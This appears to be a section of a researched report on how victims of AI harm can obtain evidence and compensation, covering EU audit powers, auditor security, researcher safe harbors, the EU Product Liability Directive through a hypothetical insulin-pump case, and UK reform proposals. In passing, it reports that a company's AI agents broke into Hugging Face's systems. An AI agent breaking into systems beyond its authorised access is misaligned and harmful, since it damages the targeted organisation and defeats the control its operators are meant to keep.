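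PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that a provider that breaks the rules, including by refusing access, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds a likely infringement and a risk of serious damage. METR, by contrast, could only have published its concerns, with Anthropic's redactions.

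When it chooses outside experts, the Commission must consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could be awkward because the organisations with the most experience of frontier models mostly gained it by working with the companies that make them.

These powers have two limits for someone harmed by an AI system. They apply to general-purpose models, so they would cover the model underneath a hiring tool but not the employer's use of the tool. National authorities will supervise that use once the rules on high-risk systems apply. The Commission must also protect business secrets. The regulation lets an accused provider see the Commission's file, with safeguards for other companies' secrets, but gives an injured person no similar right. She therefore can't count on the Commission's evidence for her own claim, though she may benefit if it acts.

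### Security, secrets and cost

Auditors can be hacked. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models and spent a large amount of its credit. In May others probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally left exposed. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive either time, but treats both as near misses. An auditor with a copy of a frontier model's weights would be a much more attractive target, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards.

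Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal ways to protect a developer's secrets during an audit. The developer can let auditors run any test they like on its own computers without letting them copy the weights, or have them work in a secure room. Auditors can also accept legal duties of confidentiality, as they do in other industries. But auditors need protection from the developer too. The publishers suing OpenAI searched its training data in a secure room, and OpenAI's engineers then erased some of their work.

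Commercial secrecy is a good reason to restrict publication but a weaker reason to restrict access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts this distinction. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it gives evaluators deep access instead. This works only if someone besides the company decides what the public can safely see. The CJEU gave that role to courts and data protection authorities when a person's access request conflicts with a trade secret, but Anthropic decides what the public can see of METR's report.

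Cost is a weak objection for a frontier developer. METR's team spent about 28 person-weeks at Anthropic (2.5 people for 11 weeks), and even if Anthropic's staff spent several times as long helping, the company could easily afford it. Cost is a stronger objection for a start-up that sells CV-screening software to a few dozen employers. For most hiring tools, an auditor could answer the most important questions at a fraction of the price by using queries and a table of outcomes by age, sex and race, and a regulator could demand more if the results looked bad.

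### Researchers without an invitation

Academics and journalists often test systems without being invited by the owners. Their terms of service may forbid fake accounts, automated queries or attempts to get around safeguards, so researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. In the United States, researchers also had reason to fear prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law.

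In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics wanted to test whether job websites' algorithms discriminated by creating fictitious profiles, which would break the sites' terms of service. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington ruled that merely breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The ruling did not stop a website from closing the academics' accounts or suing them for breach of contract.

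*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) asks AI companies to promise not to sue people, or suspend their accounts, for doing good-faith safety research and reporting their findings responsibly. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet applicants to keep out people who only pretend to do research. The promises would be voluntary, however, and a company with a lot to hide would have little reason to make them. Legislators could instead write the protection into law.

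Even with legal protection, a researcher would learn little about software like Eightfold's, which shows its scores to employers but not to applicants. She would have to send employers fictitious applications and count the interview invitations. If employers invited 10% of younger applicants and 7% of equally qualified older ones, she would need about 1,350 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Employers would waste time on all of them, and she still couldn't tell whether the software or the recruiters had caused the difference. If she could see the scores, a few dozen matched pairs might be enough.

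## Can the law give a remedy when the facts stay hidden?

The law can give a remedy for some injuries even when the facts stay hidden. If a legislature makes a company pay for harm unless the company proves that its system was not to blame, an injured person can win without learning what the system did. This is the best argument against the gateway claim, because under such a rule nobody has to find out the facts. The company has the logs, the test results and the engineers, so it can usually establish what happened much more cheaply than the victim can. If it must pay whenever the cause stays unclear, it also has a reason to keep good records, which a right of access does not give it.

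The EU's new product liability rules include much of this, but they will help people with physical injuries far more than people who lose money or a job.

### Four ways to manage without the facts

Strict liability makes someone pay for harm whether or not anyone was careless. The families suing OpenAI over the Tumbler Ridge shooting allege negligence, so they have to show what its employees knew and failed to do, which a strict liability claim would not require. Under the old rule for tigers and other dangerous animals, which is strict liability in its purest form, the keeper pays for any mauling, however good the cage was. New Zealand has gone further with a public scheme that, since 1974, has compensated people for accidental injuries regardless of who caused them. In return, they mostly cannot sue for damages.

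A milder option is a presumption, where the court treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. Suppose that 100 patients blame the same model of medical device for their injuries, that 60 of the devices were faulty, and that no patient can show whether hers was one of them. A court that demands near certainty rejects all 100 claims, so 60 people with faulty devices get nothing. A court that presumes a fault once it is 60% likely finds for all 100, which is unfair to the manufacturer in 40 cases. But the manufacturer, unlike the patients, can use its logs to identify those cases. If the logs don't show which devices were faulty, the manufacturer pays for 40 injuries it didn't cause, and its customers will probably bear some of the cost.

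Courts drew adverse inferences long before computers existed. In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy took a jewel he had found to a London goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. The judge told the jury to assume that the missing stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. Judges are usually allowed, but not required, to draw such an inference. The boy had an advantage over most people with a claim about an AI system, because he knew that there had been stones and who had taken them.

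Some products, such as medicines and aircraft, need a regulator's approval before anyone can buy them. The regulator still needs the facts about the product, but a patient doesn't need to see the trial data. Approval doesn't compensate anyone, however, and it can remove a remedy. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a heart catheter barred an injured patient's state-law claims about its safety. Under the EU AI Act, most providers of hiring software and other listed high-risk systems will check their own compliance, so outsiders may not see the evidence before release.

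### An insulin pump that gives too much

The EU law, Directive 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 directive and expressly covers software, including AI systems that run in the cloud. The claimant doesn't have to prove fault, but she must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect or the law requires.

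Suppose that in 2027 Ilona Farkas, a teacher in Budapest, buys an insulin pump whose AI software sets her doses. One night it gives her far too much insulin. Her blood sugar drops sharply, and she falls downstairs and breaks her hip. The pump's screen shows the dose, the hospital has measured her blood sugar, and the manufacturer's name is on the casing.

When she sues, Article 9 requires the court to order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, once she has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The order can cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the judge can restrict who sees trade secrets. The judge can also make the manufacturer present the evidence in a form she can understand, or compile a new document from its records. The manufacturer can ask for evidence from her too, such as a record of what she ate.

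What happens next depends on the response, because Article 10 attaches different presumptions to different situations:

| Response to the court's order | What the court presumes | What Farkas still has to show |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer withholds the log | The pump was defective | That her injury is typical of such a defect, or that the defect caused it |
| It discloses everything, but nobody can explain the dose | A defect, a causal link, or both | That proof is excessively difficult, and that what she alleges is likely |
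| It has no log because the pump could not keep one | A defect, if the law required the pump to be able to log | That the rule existed to prevent this kind of injury |
| The log shows that she entered the wrong meal | Nothing, unless she has other grounds | That a safe pump would have caught the mistake |

The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. If it withholds a log that would clear it, the presumption of a defect gives it a strong reason to reconsider. But the court would be presuming a defect that nobody has described, and Article 10 lets it presume causation only if the injury is typical of "the defect in question". The court would presumably use the defect that Farkas alleges, an overdose.

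The rule on technical complexity is the most important one for AI. Farkas has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she doesn't have to prove the difficulty or explain how the software works. She must still show that a defect, or its role in her injury, is likely. The directive gives no percentage. In Germany, where a judge must normally be fully convinced, "likely" is a meaningfully lower standard. In Ireland a claimant already wins if her account is more likely than not, so the rule may add little there. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that the European Justice Forum, which represents businesses, has asked the Commission for guidance on these presumptions.

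The rule on missing logs will help less at first. Under a recital, a product counts as unsafe if it lacks a logging function that the law requires. But the AI Act's logging duties for medical devices don't start until August 2028, and Farkas bought her pump before then. The recital also covers only whether a product can keep a log, so it wouldn't help her if the manufacturer had deleted the log after the six-month minimum.

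She does not need a log if the malfunction is obvious. If the pump had emptied its whole reservoir into her at once, the court would presume a defect, as it would for a glass bottle that exploded in normal use. If she typed 90 grams of carbohydrate instead of 9, the pump might still be defective for accepting such an absurd figure, because manufacturers have to allow for foreseeable lapses of concentration, but the court could reduce her compensation for her carelessness.

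### How strict is strict liability?

Manufacturers are still not liable if the most advanced scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, and this defence may matter a great deal for AI. A developer might invoke it for behaviour that no test had ever produced. But a recital holds a manufacturer responsible if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to decide how far the recital limits the defence, and member states can exclude the defence for some products.

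The test of defectiveness may also fit AI badly. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University observes that AI products behave, whereas traditional products have fixed conditions such as a cracked casing. The law has standards of behaviour for people and companies, but not for products. In Farkas's case, an expert may find nothing broken in the software, but the court would still have to decide what dose a safe pump would have given.

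Other rules in the directive reduce what she needs to know. If a court has already found one pump defective, another court can treat a pump from the same production series as defective without examining it. Thousands of pumps may run the same version of the software, so one expensive case could help many later claimants, unless the manufacturer settles it before the court rules.

The directive also helps people who can't find the manufacturer. Farkas can ask the shop that sold her the pump to name a responsible company in the EU or the shop's own supplier. If it names neither within a month, she can claim full compensation from the shop. This makes the information right very effective, but it only helps someone who knows which shop to ask.

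### Who gets nothing

The directive compensates people for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover pure financial loss or discrimination on their own, so it would not have helped most of the people in the cases above. Nadia Brandt lost €1,840, CK lost a phone contract, and the Houston teachers risked losing their jobs. The directive would not cover a European version of Erin Kistler's claim either, because the harm she alleges is a missed job.

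Businesses can't claim. Hugging Face's claim would fail for that reason, and would probably fail anyway because OpenAI had never put its internal prototype on the market. Companies and individuals can still sue under other national laws, but usually without these presumptions.

European equality law does give some rejected applicants a similar advantage. In *Danfoss* (1989), staff at a Danish company could not tell how it set their individual pay. The CJEU ruled that if women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the company had to prove that it was not discriminating. In *Meister* (2012), a German software company twice rejected a Russian-born engineer without an interview or a reason. The Court held that she had no right to know whether it had hired someone else, but that its refusal to give her any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination.

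These rulings come closest to giving a remedy to an applicant whom hiring software marks down. But the Danfoss employees could compare their pay, while applicants rarely know each other's names, let alone their scores. Meister suspected discrimination because the company advertised the job again after turning her down. An applicant who assumes that a better candidate got the job has no reason to ask the employer for information, so there is no refusal to use as evidence.

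### Which countries are ready?

EU governments must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. By July 2026 only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Twelve more had draft laws: Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. An August update to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) lists the same three as finished. Some of the others may have passed their laws since.

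Germany planned to meet the deadline. Its parliament first debated the bill on 4 March, according to A&O Shearman's *Germany*. *PLD Implementation Tracker* calls the disclosure rules and presumptions "particularly challenging" for German law, since German courts have traditionally expected each side to bring its own evidence. The same tracker records that France's justice ministry had not answered a question about when it would present a bill.

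If a country misses the deadline, someone like Farkas can't rely on the directive itself against a private manufacturer. She would have to ask a judge to interpret the old national law in line with the directive as far as possible, or sue the government for being late.

National laws will differ even where governments act on time. According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Sweden's official inquiry proposed keeping the presumptions but leaving out the disclosure rules, because other Swedish laws already covered disclosure. The directive lets each country decide how specific a request for evidence must be and whether people outside the lawsuit have to disclose anything. The second choice could be decisive in AI cases. If the hospital or a cloud company has the log and Farkas is suing only the manufacturer, Article 9 does not help her get it.

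### Some evidence to get evidence

Article 9 is also circular, because a claimant has to present evidence before she can obtain it. Farkas can present the pump and her hospital records, but a pedestrian knocked down by an unmarked delivery robot may have no evidence beyond a broken leg.

The CJEU has recently interpreted the same word, "plausibility", in a directive on competition law. In 2020 the European Commission found that the hotel company Meliá had restricted the sale of rooms according to customers' nationality or country of residence. Before claiming damages for Portuguese customers, the Portuguese consumer association Ius Omnibus wanted documents from Meliá to work out how much those customers had lost. Portugal's Supreme Court asked the CJEU how strong the association's case had to be at that stage.

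On 29 January 2026, in case C-286/24, the European Court of Justice set a test for disclosure that is fairly generous to claimants. According to Noerr's *ECJ on disclosure of evidence in antitrust damages cases* (2026), a claimant need not show that its case is more likely right than wrong, only that the assumption behind the claim is "reasonably acceptable". The Court reasoned that people could hardly exercise their right to compensation if they needed full proof before they could request evidence. But the claimant must make each element plausible, including the harm and its cause, and can't go on a general search for useful documents.

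The Commission's decision established that Meliá had broken the law. It was not enough on its own to make harm to Portuguese customers plausible, but it could help. Crowell & Moring's *CJEU Sets the Bar Low for Evidence Disclosure in Competition Damages Litigation* (2026) explains that the decision showed Meliá's contracts had limited tour operators' sales across Europe, which suggested that people in Portugal were affected.

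If courts apply the same test to products, Farkas will face three thresholds. She needs a reasonably acceptable assumption to obtain the manufacturer's evidence. If that evidence is too complex to settle the matter, she needs to show that a defect is likely. Otherwise she must meet the ordinary national standard of proof.

Courts might not apply the ruling to Article 9, because the CJEU relied on wording that Article 9 lacks. The competition directive requires only facts that are "reasonably available" to the claimant. A manufacturer could argue that, without those words, injured people must present more facts. That argument should probably fail, because the product directive's recitals give the same reason for disclosure, that the company knows far more than the claimant.

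A difference in timing could be more expensive for claimants. Ius Omnibus asked for documents before suing, which Portuguese law allowed, and the CJEU ruled that the competition directive covers such requests. Article 9 applies to people who are already claiming compensation in court and leaves earlier requests to national law. Farkas may therefore have to risk the cost of a lawsuit before she can see the log.

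Under the generous test, the association also did not have to discover the wrong itself, because the Commission had already investigated Meliá and published its findings. The nearest equivalent for a product is a recall or an intervention by a safety authority. A court must take either into account, but neither creates a presumption of a defect. A published report of earlier collisions would help the pedestrian greatly, but the AI Act's incident reports go to authorities that have no duty to publish them.

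### The law that the Commission withdrew

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, that would have filled some of these gaps. It covered fault-based claims for any kind of damage that national law recognised, so it could have helped people discriminated against by hiring software. A court could have ordered the provider or deployer of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, even before a lawsuit, if the company had already refused a request. If it still refused, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duty of care. In some cases the court would also have presumed that a company's fault had led to the system's output.

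The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission president Ursula von der Leyen split over whether to revive it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls a phone charger innovative when it explodes, and wanted a law that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act and needs less regulation.

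Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that the Commission's Henna Virkkunen has also said the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents. But Axel Voss, a German MEP and fellow centre-right politician, was among those who spoke of gaps in the law after the summer's hacking incidents. Sam Altman, whose company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, suggested liability rules for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks unaided.

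Under the 2024 directive, a manufacturer will be liable for an injury from defective AI software just as it is for one from a defective charger, so the charger is not the best example for van Sparrentak's side. Her point about testing is much stronger, because the directive doesn't cover a prototype that never went on the market. Kokalari's reply doesn't answer that point. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but the fines don't go to victims, and it gives victims no claim for damages.

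A better argument for waiting is that no court has yet applied the new product rules, and governments were struggling to write even those into national law. A second set of presumptions would add to the uncertainty before anyone knew how well the first set worked. This argument is reasonable for physical injuries, but experience with insulin pumps will reveal little about how to compensate people for lost jobs and loans.

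### The British proposals

The directive does not apply in Britain because the United Kingdom has left the EU. According to CMS's *UKJT consultation*, losses from AI usually stay with the victim under English law unless someone was negligent or had promised a particular result. The main exception is AI inside a physical product, which the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers. A British patient with a defective insulin pump could claim under strict liability, but one who followed bad advice from a medical app probably could not.

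On 8 October 2026 the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, opened a consultation on changing this. *Product liability* proposes extending the Act to software, AI systems and the design features of social media platforms. People could claim for lost data and, under a new framework, for psychiatric harm. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final recommendations in late 2027.

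According to the commission, reported cases suggest that claimants struggle to prove a defect and its effects, especially when the technology is complex. It also says businesses can't judge their risks because they don't know whether the Act covers their products. The commission would keep the existing defences, with some updating, which should reassure companies.

It also proposes a presumption of a defect and a way of sharing risk, but only in cases with "exceptional evidential difficulties". The EU directive refers to "excessive" difficulties, and the difference could matter. A victim will often find it excessively hard to explain what an AI system did, but if this is true of most AI systems, a company could argue that her difficulty is not exceptional.

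Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them, and that powerful developers have too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Product liability could help with the second problem by giving an injured person a claim against the manufacturer, but it would not make people aware that AI is affecting them.

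### What a victim still has to know

None of these devices removes the need for information completely, but they leave different amounts of it:

| Device | Must she know that she was harmed? | Must she know that AI was involved? | Must she know whose system it was? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for products | Yes | No, only which product harmed her | Yes, though a seller may have to tell her or pay |
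| Presumption | Yes | Usually, if she relies on technical complexity | Yes |
| Adverse inference | Yes | Usually, to say what evidence is missing | Yes |
| Approval before release | No, but she gets no compensation | No, the regulator must know | No, the regulator must know |
| Public scheme like New Zealand's | Yes | No | No |

Strict liability and public schemes are the strongest challenge to the gateway claim. Farkas could win without knowing that her pump contained any AI, and in New Zealand an injured person doesn't need to know who made the product. A legislature could set up a similar fund for injuries from AI, paid for by the companies that sell it. The EU directive already lets governments use compensation schemes for people who can find nobody to hold liable. But if a fund covered only AI, someone would have to establish that AI was involved. New Zealand avoids this problem by covering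 accidents of every kind.

Every legal route to compensation depends on the victim knowing that something happened to her. A broken hip is easy to notice. Suppose instead that the pump had given Farkas slightly too little insulin for six years and had damaged her eyesight. Diabetes often damages eyesight anyway, so she and her doctor might never suspect the pump. The three-year time limit would probably not start while she suspected nothing, but she would have no reason to ask a court for the log. The EU's legislators wrote in a recital that consumer authorities should give affected people the information they need to claim, but did not put that duty in any of the directive's articles.
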